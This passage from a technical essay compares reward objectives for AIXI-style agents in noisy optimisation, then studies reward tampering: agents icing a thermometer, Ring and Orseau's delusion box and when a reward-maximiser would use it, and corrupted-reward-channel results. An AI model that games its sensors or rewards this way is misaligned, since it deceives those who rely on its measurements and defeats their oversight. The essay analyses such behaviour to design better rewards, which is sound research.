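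A car maker with only one car to design can't use the remedy directly, though it could give the agent some practice functions first. Another option is to reward the agent along the way. For chess, Hutter suggests rewarding good moves, with the standard set so that about the better half of the agent's moves count as good, which makes the rewards as informative as possible. In function minimisation, however, such rewards would give the agent a reason to choose trials with low function values, which the final-choice objective was meant to avoid.

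The exponentially growing weights are a compromise. With γ = 3, the last cycle has a weight of 1 and all earlier cycles together have a weight of only about 0.05, but every cycle still shows the agent how readings turn into rewards. Hutter notes, though, that AIXI can no longer learn the weights easily as γ grows without limit, because the description of γ then grows too. The pure final-choice objective is this limit, so AIXI can learn weights that approximate it but can't be taught the objective itself in this way.

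### The knowledge gradient

Statisticians and engineers have worked on the final-choice problem for decades without AIXI. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) surveys methods for functions that take so much time or money to evaluate that only a few hundred trials are possible. These methods usually replace the universal prior with a Gaussian process, a model in which the values of f at any set of points have a joint normal distribution and nearby points tend to have similar values. The model uses the readings so far to calculate a posterior mean and variance for every point, including untried ones. A rule called the acquisition function then picks the next trial.

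The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new point beats the best one so far, counting zero if it doesn't. This is the quantity ⟨f⁺⟩ in Hutter's condition. Without noise it is zero at every point already tried, which agrees with his result that the agent never repeats a point. With noise it is unclear what counts as an improvement, because the agent never observes f itself. A new reading can also change the posterior mean at points tried earlier, so the best point so far may change.

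The knowledge gradient, which Frazier, Powell and colleagues developed in 2008 and 2009, avoids this difficulty by looking only at the final recommendation. *Bayesian Optimization for Non-Convex Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2024) states the principle behind it, which is that the search ends with a recommendation of the point with the best posterior mean. A trial is then worth as much as it is expected to improve that mean. For a cost, *A New Knowledge Gradient-based Method for Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2021) writes this as follows (with y for the point tried):

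$$\mathrm{KG}_n(y) := \mathbb{E}\left[\mu^*_n-\mu^*_{n+1}\;\middle|\;y_{n+1}=y\right]$$

To calculate KG for a point y, the agent first finds μ*_n, the lowest posterior mean of any point after n trials. This is the expected cost if it stopped now. For each reading that a trial at y might return, the agent then works out the new posterior means and finds the lowest, μ*_{n+1}. The knowledge gradient of y is the average fall from μ*_n to μ*_{n+1}, weighted by the probability of each reading under the agent's present beliefs. The agent repeats this for every y and tries the one with the largest knowledge gradient.

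In the greedy example with noise, the agent knows that f(0) = 2, and readings at point 1 have an error of −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. At the start, the lowest posterior mean is 2. A trial at point 1 returns 0 with probability 1/12, which shows that f(1) = 1, an improvement of 1. It returns 1 with probability 1/6, which leaves f(1) = 1 and f(1) = 2 equally likely, with a mean of 1.5 and an improvement of 0.5. No other reading brings the mean at point 1 below 2. The knowledge gradient at point 1 is therefore 1/12 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.5, or about 0.17. At point 0 it is zero because the agent already knows f(0).

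Suppose the trial returns 2. The true f(1) may be 1, 2 or 3, so its posterior mean is 2 and the two points are tied. The knowledge gradient of a second trial at point 1 is 1/9 × 1 + 2/9 × 0.5, or about 0.22. The second trial is worth more than the first was because the agent is now undecided, so even modest evidence can settle its choice. If the readings had been exact, the first trial would have been worth 0.25, the same as the expected improvement, and the second would have been worth nothing. *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) shows that the knowledge gradient and expected improvement always agree when there is no noise and the agent may recommend only points it has tried.

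The rule assumes that whoever uses the recommendation is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about its expected value. Someone who wants more certainty might reject an untried point even if it had a good posterior mean. Expected improvement suits such a person better in the noise-free case, because it considers only tried points for the final choice.

When one trial is left before the final choice, the knowledge gradient is by definition optimal for the final-choice objective, given the agent's beliefs. *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (2023) notes that rules that look only one trial ahead are not optimal in general when more trials are left. For instance, in the example with options A and B, one trial of B changes no decision, so B's knowledge gradient is zero, the same as A's. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of A, it will never test B, however many trials it has.

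*Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) states that the rule is guaranteed to find the best alternative as the number of trials tends to infinity. The guarantee applies to Bayesian ranking and selection, a standard problem that usually assumes normally distributed readings. A single reading can then be extreme enough to change the choice, so trying an uncertain option always has some value, however small. Readings limited to "success" or "failure" have no such extremes, so a single one may be unable to change the choice.

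An agent that plans to the last cycle, as AIXI does, would find that two trials of B are worth making. Such planning quickly becomes impossible in practice. With 20 actions and 10 possible readings, there are 200 combinations for one trial, 40,000 for two and about 10²³ for ten. Even planning one step ahead is hard to compute when there are many points. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) describes the rule as widely used and lists random sampling and a coarse grid of points among the usual approximations.

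It is unclear how much performance is lost by looking only one step ahead. Frazier cites experiments on a related problem, deciding whether f is above or below a threshold at each point, for which the optimal policy can be computed. In those experiments, the knowledge gradient came within 98% of the best possible performance. He thinks looking further ahead may bring little practical benefit, or may matter in problems that nobody has yet identified.

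## Rewarding the best result found: the best-outcome objective

Someone who needs only one good result may not mind which trial produces it. Under the best-outcome objective, the agent minimises the expected value of min{z_1, …, z_T}, the lowest of its outcomes. Hutter's 2000 paper defines this objective by replacing the weighted sum with the minimum. He expected the agent to behave much like the final-choice agent and did not pursue the idea. His 2003 paper calls the differences between his three objectives "subtle and important".

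Without noise, his expectation is right, because the lowest outcome is the value of the best point tried and the final-choice agent needs only one more cycle to go back to that point. In the greedy example, each of two points has a value from 1 to 4. The best-outcome agent tries both and expects a lowest outcome of 1.875 after two cycles. The final-choice agent expects 2 after two cycles and 1.875 after three. (These figures follow from Hutter's example but are not in his text.) With noise, an agent that goes back to a point may get a different reading, and the two objectives can favour different actions.

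### An option with a worse average

Suppose that option A always gives an outcome of 2, while B gives 1 or 4 with equal probability. The agent knows this and has four trials. B's mean is 2.5, so it is worse than A on average. The example is not from the literature, but the arithmetic is simple:

| Trials of A | Trials of B | Expected total | Expected best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
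| 3 | 1 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 9.5 | 1.125 |
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 1.1875 |

Under the sum objective, the agent chooses A every time. Under the final-choice objective, it has to finish with A, and it has no reason to try B earlier because it has nothing to learn from B. The best-outcome agent does best with three trials of B and one of A. The probability that at least one of the three trials of B gives 1 is 7/8, and if none does, A still gives 2, so the expected best outcome is 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 2 = 1.125. Replacing A with a fourth trial of B is slightly worse, because all four trials might then give 4.

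The agent chooses B because its outcomes vary, not to explore, since it already knows everything about both options. If the best outcome so far is m, a new outcome z lowers it by max(0, m − z), so an outcome worse than m does no harm. Once the best outcome is 2, another trial of A cannot improve it, while a trial of B lowers it by 0.5 on average. How bad B's bad outcome is doesn't matter. If B gave 1 or 100, its mean would be 50.5, but three trials of B and one of A would still give an expected best outcome of 1.125.

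### When somebody can keep the best result

This behaviour is right if the outcomes are real and somebody can keep the best one and discard the rest. Suppose a laboratory needs a single crystal with low electrical resistance. Process A always makes crystals with a resistance of 2, and process B makes crystals with a resistance of 1 or 4, with equal probability. If the laboratory has time to make four crystals, it should use B three times and A once, which gives it a 7/8 chance of getting a resistance of 1. If it minimised the average resistance instead, it would use only A and get 2.

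A factory that uses every crystal it makes should choose A. In the hospital, the outcomes are real, and nobody can keep the best one and discard the rest. If fevers last either one day or four after treatment B, one patient's quick recovery does not help the others, but an agent rewarded for the shortest fever would still prefer B for most of its patients. After the first one-day fever, its reward would no longer depend on how the remaining patients fared.

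When only the best result matters, researchers study the task as a "bandit" problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among K sources of random results, called arms, and sees only the result from the chosen arm. The usual aim is a high total. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) credits a 2005 paper by Cicirello and Smith with the version that counts only the best result. They applied it to choosing among search heuristics, rules of thumb for finding good solutions to hard problems. A randomized route planner, for instance, may find a different route on each run, and a driver needs only the shortest.

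In *Extreme bandits* (2026, first published in 2014), Carpentier and Valko study an agent that seeks the highest single result, for example when searching a computer network for the machine with a suspicious burst of connections. When lower results are better, the signs are reversed. They compare the agent with an oracle that knows all the distributions and always uses the arm with the highest expected maximum. The agent's "extreme regret" is the amount by which its expected maximum falls short of the oracle's. The oracle's arm has the heaviest tail, so very high results are most likely there. Such an arm often has a low mean, so standard bandit algorithms do badly.

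They assume that the probability of a result above x falls roughly as Cx^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is greater than 1, the expected maximum of n results is then about

$$(nC)^{1/\alpha}\;\Gamma\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for given α. A hundred times as many trials make the expected maximum ten times as large if α is 2, but only about three times as large if α is 4. With enough trials, the arm with the smallest α therefore wins, whatever the means are.

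Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, first tries every arm a minimum number of times. It then estimates α and C for each arm, allows for errors in these estimates, and picks the arm whose expected maximum could be highest. Carpentier and Valko prove that its extreme regret becomes negligible compared with the oracle's expected maximum. However, the agent cannot learn from the data how far the tails may depart from the assumed form, so it must know a limit in advance. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) compares the arms' tails in pairs and obtains similar guarantees, including for tails that fall exponentially.

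Using one arm throughout isn't always the best policy, even for an agent that knows the distributions. In the example with A and B, the oracle would use B four times and expect 1.1875, while the mixture gives 1.125. The long-run guarantees are also of little use for many costs. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) describes vanishing extreme regret as meaningful for distributions without an upper limit. The corresponding condition for costs is that they have no lower limit, but B never gives less than 1, so any policy that keeps trying B will almost certainly reach 1, and it then matters how soon it does. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015) gives a more pessimistic result for the lowest cost. It constructs sets of K problems for which a policy's expected lowest cost at certain times, averaged over the set, cannot fall below a given bound.

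Recent work applies the idea to automated machine learning, in which a program tries many ways of training a model and keeps the best one. *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025) treats this as a max K-armed problem. *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines* (2025) adapts Thompson sampling, which draws a possible value of each arm's mean from the agent's beliefs and picks the arm with the best draw. The adapted method draws possible values of each arm's best result instead. In this application the user can keep the best result, but a model's test score depends partly on which examples happened to be in the test, so the highest-scoring model may not be the best one.

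### When the luck is in the measurement

Now suppose that every crystal from process B has a resistance of 2.5, and that the meter reads it 1.5 too low or 1.5 too high. Crystals from A still read exactly 2. The readings have the same probabilities as before, so the best-outcome agent again uses B three times and expects a best reading of 1.125. If the laboratory keeps the crystal with the best reading, that crystal comes from B with probability 7/8. Its expected resistance is 7/8 × 2.5 + 1/8 × 2, or about 2.44, which is worse than the 2 the laboratory could have had by using A, even though the agent's expected reward is higher than it would be with A.

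People make a related mistake when they choose the option with the best estimate and believe the estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that such people should expect to be disappointed even if each estimate is correct on average, because an option is more likely to rank first when its error is favourable. If the estimates are costs, the proof is short. The lowest of several readings is never higher than any one of them, so its average cannot be higher than any of their means, and with noise it is usually lower. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

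The size of the bias depends on the number of readings. For independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the standard values are as follows, with a cold store at exactly 4 degrees and σ = 1 as the example:

| Readings | Expected lowest reading, relative to the true value | In the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 2 | −0.56σ | 3.44 |
| 3 | −0.85σ | 3.15 |
| 5 | −1.16σ | 2.84 |
| 10 | −1.54σ | 2.46 |
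| 30 | −2.04σ | 1.96 |
| 100 | −2.51σ | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | −3.24σ | 0.76 |

The bias grows slowly but without limit. After four readings, the expected lowest reading is 2.97 degrees, so an agent with four trials would expect a better result from this store than from one that is a degree colder and has a perfect thermometer. The agent would also choose the least accurate thermometer if it could choose its own.

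The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with equally spaced true values. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations when the spacing is zero, 0.54 when it is one standard deviation, and 0.07 when it is three. The chance of picking the best option rises from 0.33 to 0.73 and then 0.98. Their original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

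Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge and choose the option with the best posterior mean. Suppose the temperatures of different settings are normally distributed around 6 degrees with a standard deviation of 1. If the thermometer's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 3 gives a posterior mean of 4.5, halfway between the reading and the average setting. A reading of 3.2 from a thermometer with a typical error of 0.1 gives a posterior mean of 3.23, so the second setting is the better choice despite its higher reading. If the prior is right, the posterior mean is also an unbiased prediction for whichever setting the agent picks, because it takes account of every reading on which the choice depends. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post on this remedy, objected that it is often unclear which prior to use.

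*Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision maker's aim. A company that tests several treatments may want to choose the best one or to know how much the chosen one is really worth, and a method that works well for the first purpose may not work well for the second.

These corrections improve an agent's beliefs, but they don't change what its reward depends on. AIXI already uses posterior expectations. With enough experience of process B, it would correctly expect the readings to average 2.5 and the lowest of several to be close to 1. It would still choose B, because its reward depends on the lowest reading. To prevent this, the designer has to change the reward.

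### What counts as an improvement

In Bayesian optimisation, expected improvement is measured against the best value found so far, but noise makes that value uncertain. *Review and experimental benchmarking of machine learning algorithms for efficient optimization* (2023) notes that the lowest reading may be low only because of noise, and that the expected improvement at a point already tried doesn't fall to zero, so the search may return to the same local minimum too often.

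*Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization* (2022) lists several replacements for the unknown best value. The obvious one is the best reading, but noise can make a single reading so high that no real improvement would reach it. Other researchers use the best posterior mean, taken over all points or only those tried, or a quantile that allows for uncertainty.

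Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, used randomised experiments to tune systems at Facebook. They found that measuring improvement from the best posterior mean often made the search cluster its trials and explore too little. Their alternative, noisy expected improvement, averages over what the best value might be. Leaving out the constraints on other quantities that they also consider, it is

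$$\mathrm{NEI}(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \min_{i\le n} f(y_i)-f(y)\big)\;\big|\;z_1,\ldots,z_n\big]$$

To calculate it, the agent draws a possible set of true values for all the points tried so far from its posterior. It takes the lowest of these values as the best so far and calculates the ordinary expected improvement of each candidate, as if there were no noise. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

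In the greedy example with noise, a reading of 2 at point 0 leaves f(0) equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The expected improvement at point 1 is then 0, 0.25 or 0.75 respectively, so the noisy expected improvement is the average, about 0.33. If improvement were measured from the posterior mean of 2 instead, the expected improvement would be 0.25. (The numbers are not from the paper.) *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations* (2023) uses an approach between these two. It compares candidates with the point that has the best posterior mean but treats that point's true value as unknown.

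Noisy expected improvement does not count lucky readings as improvement. If the agent knows that process A gives 2 and B gives 2.5 with a bad meter, B's noisy expected improvement after a trial of A is zero, although its readings would improve on 2 by 0.5 on average. The formula also assigns no value to repeating a trial, since the true value at a point already tried cannot exceed the best true value so far. The agent could therefore have tried an excellent point without being able to tell which one it was. Letham and colleagues treat the choice of the final point as a separate step, which is trivial without noise but difficult with it. If the agent must make that choice itself, repeating a trial can be worth more than trying a new point, as in the example of the two failure rates.

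The best reading can still be useful as a standard within a search. *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves upper bounds on the cumulative regret, the expected total loss against always taking the best action, when the standard is either kind of best posterior mean. When the standard is the best reading, it proves for two common types of Gaussian process that either the cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of trials or a noisy version of the simple regret, the loss from the action finally recommended, falls quickly. These results concern how well the search does on the underlying function, so they give no reason to reward an agent for the reading itself.

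### A reward for each improvement

AIXI's format poses no difficulty for the best-outcome objective, although AIXI maximises a sum and the objective is a minimum. Let m_k be the lowest reading up to cycle k, and let m_0 be a starting value at least as high as any possible reading. The designer can then reward each improvement:

$$r_k=m_{k-1}-m_k=\max(0,\;m_{k-1}-z_k),\qquad r_1+\cdots+r_T=m_0-m_T$$

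In the sum, every m except the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only these two remain. If m_0 is 4 and the readings are 3, 4, 1 and 2, the rewards are 1, 0, 2 and 0, which add up to 3, the difference between m_0 and the lowest reading. Since m_0 is fixed, an agent that maximises its expected total reward minimises its expected lowest reading. Letham and colleagues also define improvement as the difference in utility before and after a trial, but they use true values instead of readings.

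The reward in one cycle now depends on readings in earlier cycles, which Hutter's model allows because each input can depend on the entire history. The rewards are never negative, so they don't give the agent the incentive to end its interaction that a reward of −z_k can create. The cycles must have equal weight, however, for the sum to depend only on the lowest reading. If later rewards counted for less, the agent would also gain by finding its improvements early.

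AIXI should find this reward easier to learn than the final-choice reward, because it doesn't have to wait until the last cycle to see how readings and rewards are related. However, improvements become rare. If the readings are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, the k-th reading is the lowest so far with probability 1/k, so the agent expects about 2.9 improvements in ten trials, 5.2 in a hundred and 7.5 in a thousand, counting the first reading as one. A reward of zero shows only that the reading was no better than the best so far, so an agent that sees only the reward will find it hard to learn how widely an option's results vary. The designer should therefore include the reading in the observation.

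## Rewarding the underlying value instead of the reading

Whether food in a cold store spoils depends on the temperature of the air around it, not on the thermometer reading. The owner rewards the agent for low readings only because they are the best evidence available of that temperature. The underlying-value objective instead counts the true temperature f(y) and uses the reading as evidence about it. A designer can combine this with any of the earlier objectives, so that the agent aims for a low total, a low last value or a low best value of the true temperature.

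An agent with this objective gains nothing from a reading that is low by accident. In the example of the two crystal processes, it would use process A, whose crystals have the lower resistance, no matter how often a faulty meter gave falsely low readings for crystals from B.

### When the difference matters

Under the sum objective, rewarding the readings ranks all policies correctly as long as the errors average zero given the history, so the designer can ignore f. A constant bias doesn't change the ranking either, because a thermometer that always reads one degree low lowers the total by the same amount whatever the agent does.

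A bias that differs between actions is harmful. Suppose that setting A keeps the store at 4 degrees and the thermometer shows 4. Setting B keeps it at 5 degrees but blows cold air straight at the thermometer, which shows 3. An agent rewarded for low readings chooses B every time. After ten cycles its readings total 30 instead of 40, but the food has been a degree warmer than it would have been under A.

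The agent may also be able to cause the error itself, for example by packing ice around the thermometer. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box", which sits between the environment and the agent and replaces each observation with whatever the agent has programmed it to show. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and let r̄ be its expected reward per cycle if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least P per cycle, because the agent can set its reward to 1 if the box is there. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

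$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be this confident. AIXI is a special case of their reward-maximising agent.

Even an error that averages zero matters if the designer's valuation is not linear. Suppose that the harm grows with the square of the cost, and that option B reads 1 or 4 with equal probability. If the outcome really varies, the average harm is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. If the true cost is always 2.5 and only the reading varies, the harm is 2.5² = 6.25. The difference of 2.25 is the variance of the readings. Now add an option A that always costs exactly 2.7, which gives a harm of 7.29. The agent should choose A in the first case and B in the second, although B's readings look the same in both. (These figures are a constructed example.)

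A designer who sets the reward to −z² therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the variation is real. That assumption is correct in the hospital but not in the cold store.

Squared costs cause a further problem if they have no upper limit. de Blanc (2009) shows in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined for agents whose hypotheses include all computable functions. The result depends on several assumptions, and he concedes that one of them may not be so plausible. A designer can avoid the problem by setting a maximum cost.

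### Utility over whole histories

If the latest reading is the wrong thing to reward, the designer can score everything the agent has done and observed. Ring and Orseau define their agents in this way. A utility function u gives each history h a number between 0 and 1, and the agent calculates the value of an action a from

$$v(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(hao),\qquad v(h)=w\,u(h)+\max_a v(ha)$$

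The first equation averages over the possible next observations o, using the agent's beliefs ρ. The second adds the present utility, multiplied by a time-dependent weight w, to the value of the best next action. AIXI's reward is the special case in which the utility u(h) is the last reward received.

A history contains the actions as well as the readings, so u can correct some errors. In the cold store, u could add two degrees to every reading taken at setting B and give the lowest possible value to any cycle in which the agent touches the thermometer. But the designer has to foresee every such case, and an agent that finds another way to cool the thermometer will still gain from it.

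Defining utility over histories instead of rewards does not prevent this. One of Ring and Orseau's agents receives a utility of 1 when its observations meet a fixed goal, which in the cold store might be ten readings in a row below 2 degrees. It uses the delusion box if that produces the readings faster than cooling the store would. Another agent, which seeks to predict its observations, uses the box to make them predictable. Of the four learning agents Ring and Orseau compare, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns little from observations it has programmed itself.

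Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, also lets utility depend on the history, but his agent is uncertain which utility function is correct. It weights each candidate by its probability given the history and maximises the weighted average. In the cold store, one candidate might use the readings at B unchanged while another adds two degrees to them. The agent could then learn which to use, if the designer has specified what counts as evidence for each.

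### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be well, regardless of what he can see.

His agent picks the single program that best explains its history, taking into account both the fit and the program's prior probability:

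$$q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The programs may include random steps, so q₀ can produce the same history through different sequences of internal states. In the cold store, a reading of 3 might come from a temperature of 3 and no error, or from 4 degrees and an error of −1. Writing s for a sequence of internal states, Hibbard defines

$$u(h)=\sum_s P(s\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,s)$$

The agent scores each possible sequence of states, and u(h) is the average of these scores, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each sequence after the history h. If the score is minus the true temperature, u(h) is minus the posterior mean of the temperature.

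Suppose that one of two settings keeps the store at 3 degrees and the other at 5, and that the agent does not know which is which. The thermometer is accurate unless the agent covers it with ice, when it reads 0. Over ten cycles, an agent rewarded for its readings covers the thermometer and gets a total of 0. An agent that scores the temperature in its model expects a total of 40 if it covers the thermometer, because it never finds out which setting is colder. If it leaves the thermometer alone, it expects 4 in the first cycle and 3 in each of the other nine, or 31 in all. It therefore wants an honest thermometer. (The example is invented, but the reasoning is Hibbard's.)

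Hibbard's own example has three hidden variables, each on or off, which follow a simple repeating pattern that breaks with a probability of 1% in each cycle. The agent observes two of them and receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its observations, but Hibbard proves that it will not do so once it has learned the right model, because it would lose track of the pattern and guess worse. The proof depends on the occasional breaks. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it lacks this reason to protect them. He supports the general approach with two examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

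The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has a model. In Hibbard's example, the function refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent looks for a variable in its model that fits this description. If none fits, or several do, the agent may fail or keep learning to try to find a match. Hibbard accepts that the method is impossible when nobody knows anything about the environment in advance. He expects it to work in the physical world, where a designer can describe a person or a building in words and pictures.

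An accurate model is essential too. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard remarks that agents with bad models have simpler ways to fail, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the proposal and makes explicit that the agent infers its model from the whole history, so a utility based on the model is also a function of the whole history. Hibbard's proposal is therefore formally a particular kind of utility over histories, in which the model determines how each reading should count.

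### AIXI with a general utility function

AIXI can use such a function u if there is a best policy for it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that there is one whenever u is continuous. For infinite histories, this means that for every history ω

$$u(\omega)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\omega'}u(\omega')=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\omega'}u(\omega')$$

where ω′ ranges over all histories that share their first n cycles with ω. The infimum is the worst utility still possible after those n cycles and the supremum the best, so the condition requires the gap between them to close as n grows. Events in the very distant future must make very little difference.

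Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/t for first taking an action at time t, and 0 if it waits forever. This reward has no optimal policy, and it violates the condition. After any finite wait, the agent could still act and get nearly 1, so the supremum tends to 1 rather than 0.

Every objective with a finite horizon is continuous, because nothing after cycle T counts. With an infinite horizon, a discounted sum of true temperatures is continuous if the temperatures are bounded and the agent's estimates replace the ones it cannot observe. The lowest outcome ever obtained is not. A history of outcomes of 4 for ever has a lowest outcome of 4, but a 1 might still come after any number of cycles. An optimal policy may exist even so, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. (These applications to costs are not in the paper.)

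The paper also reconsiders the programs in AIXI's prior that stop printing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, as described under the sum objective. For a general utility function, the designer must then give a utility to every history that ends early. The agent can instead treat the missing probability as ignorance, since the program has merely failed to predict. It then considers every way of distributing that probability over possible continuations and assumes the worst. Mathematically, this rule is the Choquet integral, a kind of average that works even when probabilities do not add up to one. When the possible rewards are non-negative and include zero, both interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation is a reward of zero forever.

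The two can differ when zero is not a possible reward. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Cycle t has weight 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1, and under the death interpretation always taking action 2 is worth ⅔. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst that can follow an ending is a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle. This adds ⅔, so action 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. (The paper states that the value rises, and the figure of 4/3 follows from its definitions.)

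When the thermometer in the cold store breaks, the store still has a temperature, so counting the remaining cycles as zero makes little sense if the true temperature is what matters. If temperatures lie between 1 and 4 degrees and the agent assumes the worst, it counts each cycle without a reading as 4 degrees and gains nothing by breaking the thermometer. The paper finds no strong argument that missing probability coincides with a chance of death, but it also says that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

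### The corrupted-reward theorem

All these proposals assume that the agent can learn something about the underlying value. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* examines when that is possible. Its environments have a finite number of states, between which the agent moves by its actions. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

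where the corruption function C_s may turn a true reward into any other. Visiting the state again produces the same observed reward, so averaging cannot help. The paper measures an agent by its regret, which is the expected true reward that it loses over t cycles compared with the best policy for an agent that knows the environment. Its worst-case regret, Reg(M, π), is the largest regret that policy π can suffer in any environment of a class M.

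If M contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then for every policy π

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'}\,\mathrm{Reg}(M,\pi')$$

Even the best policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which every true reward Ṙ(s) becomes 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. An agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other.

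For example, suppose that the agent observes a reward of 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. If these are correct, staying in B loses 0.5 per cycle. In the mirror image, the true rewards are 0.2 and 0.7, and staying in A loses 0.5. An agent that divides its time between A and B in any proportion loses 0.5 in total across the two environments, so it loses at least 0.25 in one of them. Tossing a coin once to choose a state achieves exactly this. (The numbers are an illustration.)

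The theorem is not very surprising, as the paper acknowledges, because a class with every corruption function lets observed rewards be unrelated to true rewards. The paper's second negative result is more troubling for the underlying-value objective. It assumes that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states are good. The agent is Bayesian and maximises expected true reward, treating the observed reward only as evidence, as the objective requires. For any q of at least 2, there are classes of such environments in which this agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 − 1/n per cycle, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, its regret can approach 0.9 per cycle, out of a possible 1. An agent that simply maximises the observed reward does equally badly.

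After exploring, the Bayesian agent settles on the state that looks best to it. The class contains another environment that produces the same observations but in which that state is the worst. This is a worst-case result, and by the agent's own beliefs no other policy has a higher expected true reward. Someone who trusts the agent's prior can therefore accept its choice, but if the prior is wrong, the agent cannot discover this from its observations.

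Richer data can let an agent learn the true rewards even when some feedback is corrupt. In the standard setting, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot check a corrupt state's reward from elsewhere. The paper proposes "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state from other states, for instance by asking a human in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really valuable. Suppose that at most q states give false information. The agent can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, it can observe the reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q observations, at most q are false and the rest agree, so the majority is correct. The Bayesian agent's regret per cycle then falls to zero in the long run.

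Where such data are unavailable, the paper suggests "quantilisation". The agent picks a state at random from all those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If there are many good states and few corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. With N states and a suitable threshold, its long-run regret per cycle is at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

This is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt and 0.19 if one in a hundred is. The agent still does not know which rewards are true, so it gives up some reward to avoid relying on a single false one.

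### Why readings alone cannot settle the value

Unlike the agents in this theorem, AIXI has a universal prior over programs, but that does not remove the problem. Suppose that the cold store always reads 3 degrees at setting A and 4 at setting B. Under one hypothesis, both readings are correct. Under another, the reading at B is correct but the true temperature at A is 5. No reading can change the relative probability of these hypotheses, just as none can distinguish the hospital from the cold store. If the agent starts with probability p for the second hypothesis, its expected temperature at A stays at 3 + 2p however many readings it gets. It chooses A if p is below one half and B if p is above it.

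The squared-cost example works the same way. If p is the probability that option B's variation is real, B's expected harm is 6.25 + 2.25p. Option A's harm is 7.29, so the agent prefers B only if p is below about 0.46.

The universal prior does supply a value for p. A program that includes a thermometer error needs extra code, and ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less probable than one without. This gives the agent a reason to trust its instruments by default. But on a different universal computer U, the advantage might be smaller or go the other way. In ordinary prediction this matters less and less as data accumulate, because the data eventually outweigh the prior. Here the data never favour either hypothesis, so the influence of U is permanent. (This argument applies the theory of universal priors to the cold store and does not come from the cited papers.)

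The corrupted-reward paper gives an example with a human in place of a thermometer. The agent watches the human to learn which of two states the human prefers. The human appears to choose the second state, which may reflect a true preference or a misperception that occurs only in that state. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the agent considers misperception less likely, it stays in the second state forever, and if it is wrong, it incurs the greatest possible regret.

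The designer must also define where f is in each hypothesis. In AIXI's formula, the rewards stand outside the sum over programs, because every program in the sum has printed the same rewards. An underlying value may differ from program to program, so it has to go inside:

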